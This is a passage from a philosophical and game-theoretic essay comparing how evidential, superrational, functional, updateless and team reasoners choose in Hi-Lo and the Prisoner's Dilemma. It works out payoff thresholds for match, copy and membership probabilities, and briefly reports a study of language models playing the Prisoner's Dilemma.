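Several other theories recommend Hi, and Gold and Colman ask whether any of them shows that choosing it is rational. According to social projection theory, people expect others to behave as they do themselves. Ann would then expect a payoff of 2 from Hi and 1 from Lo, as an evidential decision theorist would. Gold and Colman accept this as an account of how people think, but they agree with causal decision theorists that the reasoning is not rational.

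In virtual bargaining theory, Ann asks what she and Bob would agree on if they could talk. They would agree on the warm room, but Gold and Colman see no rational grounds for expecting Bob to keep an agreement that nobody made. A similar problem arises for the idea that Hi is right because it stands out. Ann still needs a reason to do her part in the outcome that stands out, and Gilbert noted that it would be circular to give its standing out as that reason.

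John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They regarded it as temporary, and Harsanyi later gave it up because of Robert Aumann's argument about a related game, the Stag Hunt. In Aumann's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both chase hares. If only one hunts the stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever she plans to do herself, so if she promises to hunt it, her partner learns nothing about her plans. This isn't true of Hi-Lo, where Ann wants Bob to go to the warm room only if she is going there too. Aumann's argument is therefore no reason to doubt Hi, though the axiom still doesn't explain why Hi is rational.

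The fact that a profile is best for the pair doesn't by itself show that Bob will do his part. But a team reasoner's premises already cover what Bob thinks, so team reasoning avoids the complaint about virtual bargaining.

### Copies with different inputs

Suppose Ann and Bob are exact copies, except that each has a slip of paper with their own name on it. Unless Ann's graph has an arrow between the decision function's outputs for "Ann" and "Bob", she can set only her own output. She then has to estimate the chance that Bob's output is Hi, and Hi is the better choice only if that chance is above one in three. If both copies start with a lower estimate, both choose Lo, and neither can find a mistake in their own reasoning.

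The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a case like this with only one person. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent is in effect playing Hi-Lo with a version of itself that saw the other result. After seeing heads, an agent following UDT1, Dai's original theory, takes the $20 only if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that it would have taken $20 after tails. It may therefore take the $10, even though the coin toss doesn't change the amounts on offer.

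UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy, always takes the $20. For the copies named Ann and Bob there are four policies:

| Policy | Ann chooses | Bob chooses | Each gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hi whatever the name | Hi | Hi | 2 |
| Lo whatever the name | Lo | Lo | 1 |
| Hi if "Ann", Lo if "Bob" | Hi | Lo | 0 |
| Lo if "Ann", Hi if "Bob" | Lo | Hi | 0 |

Unlike the numbered-copies game, this game has no tie to break. The team reasoner ranks the same four profiles, with the same scores.

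People who work on updateless decision theory disagree about whether Hi-Lo needs policies. They have argued over a game in which Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. Each player gets $100 if both press 1, $200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons.

One side holds that UDT1 can solve this. It imagines an agent that acts only on what it can prove and looks for proofs of statements such as "if every copy of me that sees this presses button 2, I get $200". Two copies that see the same thing can easily prove this, and can also prove that pressing button 1 would get them only $100. On this view, UDT1.1 is meant for reaching equilibria that UDT1 can't reach at all, not for choosing among equilibria. An example is the game where the experimenter tells each copy which button to press.

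The other side thinks UDT1 wins the button game only by assuming something about how the two players' outputs are correlated, and that nothing in the theory would reliably lead an agent to that assumption. An agent that compares whole policies doesn't need the assumption. The best policy is one equilibrium among several, so choosing it is a way of choosing among equilibria.

The proof works if the rooms are identical, because both players then receive the same input. If one door says "Alice" and the other "Bob", the payoff no longer depends only on what the copies that see "Alice" do. An agent that relies on proof can't prove anything useful about either button, and one that relies on probabilities should again choose Hi only if it thinks the other player is more than one-third likely to do so. The case for choosing policies is therefore stronger in practice, because two players rarely receive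 exactly the same input.

Alice could instead ignore her name, since it makes no difference to the payoffs. That would work here, but she would need a rule for deciding which differences to ignore. In the numbered-copies game, the numbers make no difference to the payoffs either, but the copies can be sure of getting paid only by using them. Schwarz finds that functional decision theory lacks an account of what else would change if the function's output were different, and such a rule would be part of that account.

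### A partner who runs something else

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out that a functional agent stops cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its partner doesn't share its decision function. In that game, the agent at least knows to defect instead. In Hi-Lo, a functional theorist whose partner is a stranger has to estimate what he will do and respond to it. If he is trying to do the same with her, they face the original puzzle again. She may know from experience that most people choose Hi, which is a good reason to choose it too, but a causal decision theorist could use the same evidence in the same way.

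One suggestion is that updateless theory doesn't require players to share code when they all want the same thing. In such a game, everyone following the best joint plan is an equilibrium that gives them all as much as they can get. Perhaps each player can then follow that plan without proving theorems about the others' minds. The others would only have to be sensible enough to see the plan, since they have nothing to gain by cheating.

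The objection is that the plan is best for Ann only if Bob follows it. If he has for some reason settled on the cold room, she shouldn't go to the warm one. The suggestion may entitle her to assume he will follow the plan, but her reason for following it still depends on that assumption.

This suggestion is close to team reasoning, which doesn't require shared code. Ann might list all four profiles while Bob eliminates the bad ones one by one, and their minds might differ in every other way. They only need to identify with the pair, want the same thing for it and know this about each other. But if Bob doesn't see the two of them as a team, Ann can't rely on him, just as the functional theorist can't rely on a stranger.

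A functional theorist might reply that two team reasoners do share a function, the one that takes a game and returns the best profile. The player's name is not an input, so the function would link even two strangers with different names. This describes Bob's reasoning very broadly, and the theory has no rule for how broadly to describe it. If the description is acceptable, the functional theorist can also expect to meet Bob in the warm room. But she would then be relying on him to work out what is best for the pair and do his part in it, as a team reasoner does.

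### The best shared strategy is an equilibrium

In Hi-Lo, the superrational choice is also a best response to itself. The same is true in every symmetric game where all players always get the same payoff. If all players use the strategy, possibly randomised, that gives the highest expected payoff when everyone uses it, no player can do better by switching alone.

The proof for two players is short. Suppose they share a strategy, but Ann could raise the expected payoff by some amount g if she alone switched to a different choice. By symmetry, Bob could do the same. Now let each of them, independently, make the switch with a small probability ε. The chance that exactly one switches is 2ε(1 − ε), and the payoff then rises by g on average. The chance that both switch is ε², and the payoff then changes by some amount h, which may be a large loss. The expected change is

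2ε(1 − ε)g + ε²h.

When ε is small enough, this is positive however bad h is, because ε² is so much smaller than ε. So if Ann could gain by switching alone, a slightly different shared strategy would be better for both. Therefore, when no shared strategy is better, she can't gain by switching alone.

In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) applied properties of common-interest games to elections in which voters want the same result but have different information. According to jury theorems, such elections produce better results, on average, than any one voter would choose alone. The simplest versions assume that people vote for whatever their own information favours, but strategic voters might not. McLennan showed that these versions have counterparts for strategic voters, because the best way of voting that everybody can share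 is an equilibrium and does at least as well as any other shared way.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues extended the result to strategies that are only locally best, meaning that no small change in the shared strategy would improve on them. Their example has two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. If the taxis choose different groups, both trips get made, and otherwise only one does. The best strategy that the taxis can share is to toss a fair coin, which gives them 1.5 trips on average. If one taxi tosses a coin, the other can't improve on 1.5. Both trips would be certain only if both taxis stopped tossing coins and chose different groups.

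Lo is also locally best, so the theorem implies that it is an equilibrium. If Ann and Bob both choose Lo, each gets 1, but if they both start choosing Hi one time in a hundred, each gets about 0.98. The theorem guarantees that the best shared strategy is an equilibrium, but not that every equilibrium is the best shared strategy. The mixed equilibrium isn't even locally best, since any change in the shared strategy raises both players' payoffs.

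Players who improve their shared strategy by small steps can therefore end up at Lo. The slope of their payoff is 6p − 2, which is negative when p is below 1/3, so players who start in that range will move towards choosing Lo for certain. Once there, neither can improve the payoff by changing strategy alone. Emmons and colleagues tried two step-by-step methods on randomly generated games, and in the harder ones a single run found the best known shared strategy as rarely as 24 per cent of the time. The superrational player avoids ending up at Lo because she compares Hi and Lo directly.

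An approximate version of the theorem covers players whose payoffs are nearly equal. It doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 if their choices differ.

### Are copies a team?

In economists' team theory, a team is any group whose members share one payoff. By this definition, two copies playing Hi-Lo are clearly a team, but so are Ann and Bob when they are stuck at the station. It is harder to say whether copies reason as a team.

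Two copies of a causal decision theorist don't always choose Hi, even if they have the same payoffs and code and know that they do. If each thinks the other will probably choose Lo, both choose Lo. Two copies of a functional decision theorist with the same input choose Hi, each by asking what would follow from her own procedure's output. She can ask this without a group objective, even when the copies want different things, as twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma do.

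UDT1.1 is much closer to team reasoning, because its agent also does its part in the best joint plan. The remaining difference is that this agent thinks of itself as one algorithm running in several places, while Bacharach's team reasoner thinks of herself as one member of a group.

Even this difference is not sharp. Gold and Colman note that a person's momentary selves have the same coordination problems as separate people if their preferences differ. Team reasoning can treat the whole person as the team these selves belong to. Emmons and colleagues mention that one player who forgets her earlier moves can be treated as several players who all use the same strategy.

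However, a team can give its members different parts, which copies with identical inputs can't reliably play. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that each choose a, b or c. They get a reward of 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they would get the larger reward only about 39 per cent of the time, so the best strategy they can share is to choose a.

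A team reasoner who ranked every profile would find ten tied for best, each with a different robot choosing b, so she could draw no conclusion from her schema. She would choose a only if she first restricted the team to plans that its members could follow without knowing which robot they were. If the robots were numbered, an updateless agent could do better by adopting the policy that robot 1 chooses b and the others choose c.

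## When each view cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Unlike in Hi-Lo, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can gain by departing alone from the best shared choice. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Superrational players, functional decision theorists and team reasoners can all still cooperate, but for different reasons. A small change in what Ann knows about Bob is often enough to make them choose differently from one another.

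### Three reasons to cooperate

Suppose Ann and Bob reason alike from the same information, think of themselves as a pair, and know all this about each other. These conditions are as strong as any of the views could require.

A superrational Ann believes that Bob will reach the same answer as she does because they are both rational. She therefore expects 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates. A functional decision theorist compares the same two payoffs, because she thinks one function determines both her act and Bob's. On either view, Ann is trying to get the most money for herself. She would defect if she thought it would get her 5, but she thinks that if she defected, Bob would have defected too.

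A team reasoner can cooperate without thinking that her choice has any bearing on Bob's. She does her part in mutual cooperation because it gives the pair a total of 6, more than any other outcome. Christopher Woodard calls such reasons "pattern-based", meaning that an act can be worth doing because it belongs to a good pattern of action, whether or not it causes the rest of the pattern. For example, an alto has a pattern-based reason to sing her line even though the tenors would sing theirs without her.

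Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, objects to describing team reasoning as a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann and Bob are a single agent choosing among four outcomes, that agent doesn't face a dilemma, and a game theorist has no reason to revise the verdict on two separate players. Bermúdez makes a similar point about players who are sure they are alike. Both are right about how the Prisoner's Dilemma is defined. But a payoff table doesn't show how alike the players are or whether they see themselves as a pair, so a player still has to work out which game she is in.

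### Changing one fact at a time

The table below shows what Ann should do on each view when one fact about Bob changes. It assumes that Bacharach's team wants the largest total payoff.

| | Superrational | Functional | Bacharach's team reasoner | Sugden's team reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob follows causal decision theory | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Bob has already chosen, but Ann hasn't seen his choice | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
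| Ann has seen Bob cooperate | Defect | Cooperate if Bob based his choice on predicting hers | Cooperate | Cooperate if Bob was doing his part in the team |
| Ann has seen Bob defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will defect, so Ann gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Hofstadter says that you should defect whenever you think your decision is independent of the others', and here Ann knows that it is. If Bob were perfectly rational and reason gave everyone the same answer, that answer would be to defect, so a superrational Ann has to say that Bob has made a mistake. A functional decision theorist only has to say that he is running a different procedure, so her graph has no arrow from her procedure's output to his act.

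Bacharach's team reasoner still cooperates, to maximize the total payoff, and gets 0. This is the hardest result in the table to accept, because Ann gives up 1 so that Bob, who is not trying to help her, can have 4 more. But the result depends on the team's objective. If the team cared only about the smaller of the two payoffs, a mismatch would be worth 0 to it and mutual defection 1, so Ann would defect.

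Sugden's team reasoner defects because she has no assurance that Bob will cooperate. She also defects in Sugden's later version, because cooperating alone would leave her with 0, and she can guarantee herself 1 by defecting.

**Bob has already chosen.** Game theorists call choices simultaneous when neither player can see the other's, so it doesn't matter to them if Bob chose yesterday. It doesn't matter to Hofstadter either, as his sealed envelopes illustrate. It also doesn't matter to the functional decision theorist, because Bob's choice depended on the same decision function that hers depends on now.

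The order of play can matter to a functional theorist if both players know who went first, because their inputs then differ, as they did for the copies with names on their slips. She can avoid this problem by choosing a policy for both positions. If she is equally likely to be in either position, cooperating in both is worth 3, cooperating in one and defecting in the other is worth 2.5 (the average of 0 and 5), and defecting in both is worth 1, so she still cooperates.

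Ann can still use team reasoning when Bob has already chosen and she doesn't know his choice. She can reason that mutual cooperation was the best plan and that Bob, as a member of the team, has carried out his half. It may seem odd to ask what "we" should do at this point, since only two of the four outcomes are still possible. On Sugden's version of team reasoning, she needs assurance that Bob has cooperated rather than that he will, and a promise he made last week would give her either.

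**Ann has seen what Bob chose.** The superrational argument relies on the envelopes staying sealed. After Ann reads that Bob has cooperated, she is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 5, and it no longer helps to ask what would happen if they both gave the same answer. A superrational player could still cooperate by following Oesterheld's advice to act as she would have committed to beforehand, but that advice goes beyond the argument from symmetry.

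For the functional theorist, the closest parallel is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor adds the million only if she predicts that the player, on seeing it there, will leave the other box with its $1,000. Causal and evidential theorists who see the million take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the player should take only the million. If her procedure's output on seeing a full box were "take both", she would probably be looking at an empty one. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, players who leave the $1,000 behind average $990,010, and players who take it average $11,000. (Both figures assume that players take both boxes if the million isn't there.)

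They think this problem is equivalent to a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers her a ride if she promises to pay $1,000 when they reach the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but is very good at detecting lies. Causal and evidential decision theorists would see nothing to gain by paying once they had already had the ride, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, and so gets the ride.

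Ann is in the hitchhiker's position if Bob chose by predicting how she would respond. Suppose he is right with probability a, and cooperates only if he expects her to reciprocate. If she is someone who reciprocates, she gets 3 when he is right and 1 when he is wrong, since they then both defect. Her average is 1 + 2a. If she is someone who always defects, she gets 1 when he is right and 5 when he is wrong, an average of 5 − 4a. Reciprocating is therefore better if a is above 2/3.

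Bob may cooperate even if he is a causal decision theorist. He defects when he and Ann choose separately because his choice has no effect on hers, but if she will respond to what she sees him do, cooperating can get him 3 instead of 1. If he cooperated because of a coin toss, though, a functional decision theorist in Ann's position defects and takes the 5.

Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates whichever choice she sees Bob make, since cooperating raises the total payoff. Sugden's team reasoner normally has a team reason to cooperate if Bob cooperated, because his choice is good evidence that he is team reasoning and trusts her to do the same. She has no such reason if she knows he only tossed a coin. If he defected, he hasn't done his part, so she needn't do hers.

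### When different choices pay more

In all these cases, mutual cooperation gives the highest average and total payoff. This is not true of the following example, which was invented for this comparison. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

Defecting still dominates, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected payoff of 5, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the game fails a further condition that most writers, including Gold and Colman, put on a Prisoner's Dilemma. One reason for the condition is that without it, two people playing repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

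If two superrational players each cooperate with probability p, each can expect

3p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 6p².

The slope of the expected payoff is 8 − 12p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so each player should roll a die, cooperate on 1 to 4 and defect on 5 or 6. Both then cooperate with probability 4/9, only one cooperates with probability 4/9, and both defect with probability 1/9. The average payoff is 11/3, or about 3.67 each. Hofstadter's letter to his friends included a payoff table with a stronger temptation to defect, and he left his readers to work out whether rolling dice would help there.

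Unlike the best shared strategy in Hi-Lo, this one is not an equilibrium. Against a partner who cooperates two times in three, Ann would get 7 on average by defecting and 2 by cooperating. She rolls the die only because she thinks Bob will use whatever strategy she uses.

Two functional decision theorists who are copies can also do this, but each needs a separate source of randomness, such as a die. If each copy worked out a "random" number in its head by the same method, they would get the same number and make the same choice. The best they could do then would be to cooperate and get 3 each.

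A team that wants the largest total gets 6 if both players cooperate, 10 if only one does and 2 if neither does. So it wants one cooperator and one defector, which gives its members 5 on average. But two profiles fit that description, and Ann and Bob can't tell which to play unless something distinguishes their positions. Otherwise, the best they can do is randomise, as the superrational players do. If Ann is Bacharach's team reasoner and has seen Bob cooperate, she now defects for the good of the pair, because 10 is more than 6.

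Sugden's team reasoner would reject a plan that gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, since Ann could have guaranteed herself 1. If they first tossed a coin to decide who cooperates, each could expect 5, which seems a good bargain for both, but whoever lost the toss would still end up with 0. Whether this counts as mutual advantage depends on whether they judge it before or after the toss.

Updateless copies can reach the same average of 5 while each cares only about its own payoff. Suppose each copy receives a slip that says "first" or "second", with an equal chance of getting either one. The policies are:

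| Policy | Payoff to "first" | Payoff to "second" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only "first" cooperates | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Only "second" cooperates | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The copies can break the tie alphabetically, as in Dai's game, so that the copy whose slip is marked "first" cooperates and the one whose slip is marked "second" defects. The copy that cooperates gets 0, though it would get 1 by defecting. An agent that chose only an output for the input "first", and expected the other copy to defect, would defect and get 1.

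A copy that might have been either player averages the two payoffs, which ranks the policies as the total does. It can therefore be as self-sacrificing as Bacharach's team reasoner. If the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the second copy sees the first one's choice, their best policy is for both to cooperate, but the first copy might slip and defect. The two then average 2.5 if the second copy cooperates and 1 if it defects. So under the policy that is best before either knows its role, the second copy cooperates and gets 0. Ann would defect in the same situation if she had always known that she would move second, because she would never have had a chance of being the one who gained.

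### Hurley on partnership and evidence

Functional decision theorists think that cooperating with a twin and taking one box in Newcomb's problem are right for the same reason. In 1991 the philosopher Susan Hurley suggested a different explanation of why both choices appeal to people. She observed that many people feel drawn to cooperate with someone like them, or to take one box, but far fewer would give up a harmless pleasure because the people who enjoy it tend to have an illness. Evidential reasoning applies equally well to all these cases, so something else must explain why the first two choices are more appealing.

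Hurley (2005), in *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading*, argues that cooperative reasoning makes sense in some of these cases but not in others. Her method is to work out the consequences of what a unit of activity does, holding fixed whatever happens outside it. If the unit is Ann alone, Bob's choice is fixed, and she does better by defecting. If the unit is Ann and Bob, neither choice is fixed, and they do better by cooperating. Ann can't bring about mutual cooperation by herself, but she and Bob together can by ordinary causes, so neither has to treat an act as evidence.

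Hurley thought that people facing Newcomb's problem naturally assume they share a similar power with the predictor. Together, the two could ensure that the million is in the box and that the player leaves the $1,000. She considered this assumption unwarranted, so she could explain why taking one box is tempting without defending that choice. Hurley (2003) returns to the idea in a note in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality*, saying that some but not all supposed cases of evidential reasoning can be read as collective action.

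Whether the predictor could be a partner depends partly on what it wants. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) argues that a Newcomb problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when the player and the predictor would both prefer one box being taken and predicted to two. A predictor that only wants to be right is indifferent between these outcomes, so it has nothing to gain from a partnership. Sobel also thinks that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, a narrower claim than Lewis's.

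Hurley's explanation and the functional theorist's agree about many cases. A lesion can't act as a partner, and it doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure. The same is true of the termites in the story of the honest predictor's letter. Ann and the predictor couldn't remove them by working together.

The hitchhiker is a better test. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers think that the hitchhiker should pay but that a player who sees two full boxes should take both, when the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that the stories draw attention to different things, or that refusing to pay the driver feels like a betrayal, and conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing don't deserve much trust. Hurley's account predicts the difference, because the driver has made an agreement with the hitchhiker and benefits if the hitchhiker keeps it, while the predictor has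 agreed to nothing and may not care what the player does. Her account better explains what attracts people in these cases. But Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with what people ought to do, and if they are right about that, the hitchhiker and the player should both give up $1,000.

Hurley's account also covers partners who have little in common. Suppose Bob makes decisions quite differently from Ann but is willing to do his part. A functional decision theorist in Ann's place would find no link between their choices and would defect, unless Bob was predicting what she would do. The two can still achieve mutual cooperation, and many people would feel drawn to it. But, as before, Ann lacks a reason of her own to act as part of the pair when she could let Bob cooperate and take the payoff of 5.

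The hardest case for Hurley is one that Lewis described, in which nobody predicts anything and the million depends on what a replica of the player does. If the replica is a simulation that gains nothing from the result, the player has no partner to cooperate with. If she still feels that she should take one box, she could be making the mistake Hurley described, by thinking of the simulation as a partner. But she might simply have noticed that the simulation will do what she does, in which case the functional theorist describes her reason more accurately.

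## What each view requires a player to believe about the partner

If somebody tells Ann that she and Bob are 80 per cent alike, she still doesn't know whether to cooperate with him. The figure could be any of three probabilities:

- The match probability, q, is the chance that Bob's choice is the same as Ann's.
- The copy probability, r, is the chance that Bob runs Ann's procedure on Ann's input. If he does, he chooses whatever she chooses. If he doesn't, his choice doesn't depend on hers.
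- The membership probability, ω, is the chance that Bob team reasons, and so does his part in whatever is best for the two of them.

Evidential decision theorists and superrational players both use the match probability. It is 1 in Hofstadter's argument and can be lower in Oesterheld's version. Functional decision theorists use the copy probability, and Bacharach's team reasoners use the membership probability. Sugden's team reasoners need reason to believe that Bob will do his part, and Sugden doesn't express this as a number.

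One of these probabilities can be high while another is zero. A loyal friend who reasons nothing like Ann may be certain to do his part in any joint plan, so ω is 1 and r is 0. Two functional decision theorists may be exact copies who never think of themselves as a pair, so r is 1 and ω is 0. If Bob tosses a coin, r and ω are both 0, but he still matches Ann's choice half the time.

An evidential theorist needs the probability of a match given each of her possible acts, which can differ from how often people match overall. Suppose 95 per cent of people defect whoever they are playing with. Two strangers then make the same choice 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but this gives neither of them a reason to cooperate, because if Ann cooperates, the chance that Bob has done the same is only 5 per cent. A single match probability q is enough only if a match is equally likely whether a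 player cooperates or defects.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) encountered the ambiguity in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, where AI language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma. They first told each model that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent, which the models interpreted in at least three ways: as a general likeness in style or values, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, and as the chance that both answers came from the same distribution. The final wording defined the percentage as how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions about the same problem, but didn't specify what a partner does when it reaches a different conclusion. In their written reasoning, the models usually assumed that such a partner would defect, which treats the percentage as a copy probability. In a few cases they assumed it would do the opposite of what they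 did, which treats the percentage as a match probability.

### Thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the match probability q is the same whichever choice Ann makes. Cooperating gets her 3 if Bob matches her and 0 if he doesn't, so it is worth 3q. Defecting gets her 1 if he matches her and 5 if he doesn't, so it is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better if 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

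The chance of a match may depend on her choice. Let q₁ be that chance when she cooperates and q₂ the chance when she defects. She should then cooperate if 3q₁ + 4q₂ is more than 5. In the population where 95 per cent defect, q₁ is 0.05 and q₂ is 0.95, so the sum is 0.15 + 3.80 = 3.95 and she defects.

To use the copy probability, Ann also needs the chance c that a partner who isn't a copy will cooperate. Cooperating gets her 3 from a copy and an average of 3c from anyone else. Defecting gets her 1 from a copy and an average of 1 + 4c from anyone else. Cooperating is therefore better if

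2r > (1 − r)(1 + c), which is the same as r > (1 + c)/(3 + c).

The threshold is 1/3 if everyone who isn't a copy defects, and 1/2 if they all cooperate. It rises with c, the share of non-copies who cooperate, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector.

Suppose r is 0.4 and c is 0. Ann expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. If she mistook r for a match probability, she would expect 1.2 from cooperating and 3.4 from defecting. The second calculation assumes that Bob does the opposite of whatever she does in the other 60 per cent of cases, so he would cooperate if she defected. The two rules agree when a partner who isn't a copy tosses a fair coin. The copy threshold is then 3/7, and a partner with that copy probability matches her with probability 3/7 + (1/2)(4/7) = 5/7.

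These thresholds compare always cooperating with always defecting. A functional theorist can sometimes do better by randomising, provided that a copy would randomise independently. If r is 0.4 and c is 0, cooperating with probability 3/4 gives her an expected payoff of 1.225, slightly more than the 1.2 from always cooperating. When c is 0, she should cooperate some of the time if r is between 1/4 and 1/2, and always if r is 1/2 or more. Randomising helps because a mismatch gives the two players a total of 5, while one mutual cooperation and one mutual defection give them an average total of 4 per game.

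Bacharach's team reasoner draws no conclusion about Bob from her own choice. She compares plans for the team, in which each player identifies with the group with probability ω and otherwise defects. Gold gives the general formula for what each plan is worth. If the plan is for members to cooperate, both players cooperate with probability ω², only one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and both defect with probability (1 − ω)². If the team wants the largest total payoff, it can expect

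6ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)² = 2 + 6ω − 2ω².

The team's expected total is 2 under a plan in which nobody cooperates and 2 + 3ω under a plan that requires only one of the two to cooperate. Full cooperation beats both for any ω above 0, but Ann takes the risk. If ω is 0.1, full cooperation raises the team's expected total from 2 to 2.58, while Ann, if she identifies with the team, can expect 0.3 from cooperating, compared with 1.4 from defecting.

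The threshold is higher if the team ranks a mismatch below mutual defection. Gold rescales the team's objective so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection 0 and a mismatch some negative number u. Members should then cooperate if ω is at least 2u/(2u − 1). A team that cares only about the smaller of the two payoffs values these outcomes at 3, 1 and 0, which rescale to 1, 0 and −1/2, so ω has to be at least 1/2.

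Sugden gives no such threshold, and Senci doubts that there is a real answer to how probable Bob's cooperation must be before Ann should cooperate, since she would do better by defecting anyway. One could propose that Ann should expect a payoff of at least 1, which she can guarantee herself, and this would require ω to be at least 1/3. But Gold points out that when Sugden's team reasoners are uncertain about each other, they wait for assurance rather than maximise expected payoff.

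### Thresholds in Hi-Lo

In Hi-Lo, Hi is worth 2q and Lo is worth q, so any match probability above 0 favours Hi.

With copies, let h be the chance that a partner who isn't a copy chooses Hi. Hi is worth 2r + 2h(1 − r) and Lo is worth r + (1 − r)(1 − h). Hi is therefore better if

r + (1 − r)(3h − 1) > 0.

When h is at least 1/3, any r above 0 is enough to favor choosing Hi. When h is 0, r has to be above 1/2. A higher h therefore lowers the copy threshold for choosing Hi, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a higher c raises the copy threshold for cooperating.

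A team also has to consider what non-members do. If each player chooses Hi with probability P, the expected payoff is 3P² − 2P + 1. P is ω + (1 − ω)h if members choose Hi and (1 − ω)h if they choose Lo, so members should choose Hi if ω + 2(1 − ω)h is more than 2/3. This again holds for any ω above 0 when h is at least 1/3. When h is 0, ω has to be above 2/3. The corresponding copy threshold is only 1/2, because the team chooses its plan before anyone knows who will identify and so also counts the cases in which Bob identifies and Ann doesn't.

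| What Ann estimates | Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if | Choose Hi in Hi-Lo if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match probability q (evidential, superrational) | q > 5/7 | q > 0 |
| Copy probability r (functional) | r > (1 + c)/(3 + c), between 1/3 and 1/2 | r + (1 − r)(3h − 1) > 0 |
| Membership probability ω (Bacharach, team wants the largest total) | ω > 0 | ω + 2(1 − ω)h > 2/3 |
| Assurance (Sugden) | She has reason to believe that Bob will do his part | She has reason to believe that Bob will do his part |

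Most people choose Hi, so h is well above 1/3 and the Hi-Lo conditions are easy to meet in practice. But a best-response reasoner who knew this would also choose Hi, so the conditions matter only for players who know very little about each other or have reason to expect Lo.

### Who has to know what

An evidential theorist needs just her own estimate of q, and Bob's opinion of her matters only if it helps her improve that estimate. Hofstadter's argument for setting q at 1 requires much more, because each player has to count on the others to be superrational and to count on everyone else in turn. A little doubt about that can grow into the reverberant doubt he described in Wolf's Dilemma.

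The functional case needs more than r, because Ann's beliefs are part of the input to her procedure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, both twins know that they reason in the same way. Suppose instead that an experimenter tells only Ann. Bob, who has the same mind, thinks he is playing with a stranger and defects. Ann's input now differs from his, so she should defect as well unless she has some other reason to link their choices. If Bob is a copy with the same input, he has the same beliefs about her as she has about him, and so on at every further level, so their likeness is already common knowledge between them.

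Small differences in estimates of r, the chance of meeting a copy, matter near the threshold. Suppose Ann and Bob both follow functional decision theory and think that anyone who isn't a copy defects, but Ann estimates r at 0.35 and Bob estimates it at 0.30. By the strict definition, they aren't copies of each other. Under the rule in the table, Ann cooperates and Bob defects, so Ann gets 0.

Gold explains that someone who identifies with the group might know ω because, in coming to see the problem as "ours", she also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. If only some of the people who identify go on to team reason, ω is the chance of identifying multiplied by the chance of then team reasoning, so chances of 0.8 and 0.5 give an ω of 0.4. If the team wants the largest total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its members should cooperate at any ω above 0, so they don't need to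 know its exact value. Sugden's reasoner has to believe the most about her partner, Bob, because her assurance must cover what he has reason to believe about her.

### What could justify these beliefs

Senci distinguishes four ideas of similarity in game theory: superrationality, magical thinking, similarity that people learn about from experience, and the Harsanyi-Aumann doctrine, according to which rational people with the same information must think alike.

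People usually rely on experience when they expect somebody to think as they do. The philosopher Adam Morton suggested that people with a common goal can predict each other by solving the problem themselves and expecting the others to reach the same solution. Senci objects that this doesn't tell Ann what the solution is. By putting herself in Bob's place, she learns that they would both benefit if they both chose Hi. If that showed that she should choose Hi, it would also show that Bob will. But whether it does is the original problem, and imagining Bob facing it too doesn't solve it.

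A record of past agreement can also mislead. Kundu and colleagues imagine two agents that know only that they gave the same answers 95 per cent of the time over many tests. If the tests were mostly sums, any two competent calculators would agree as often, and this would show very little about how they decide whether to cooperate. The record is better evidence of a high copy probability if it comes from problems on which different kinds of reasoner would disagree.

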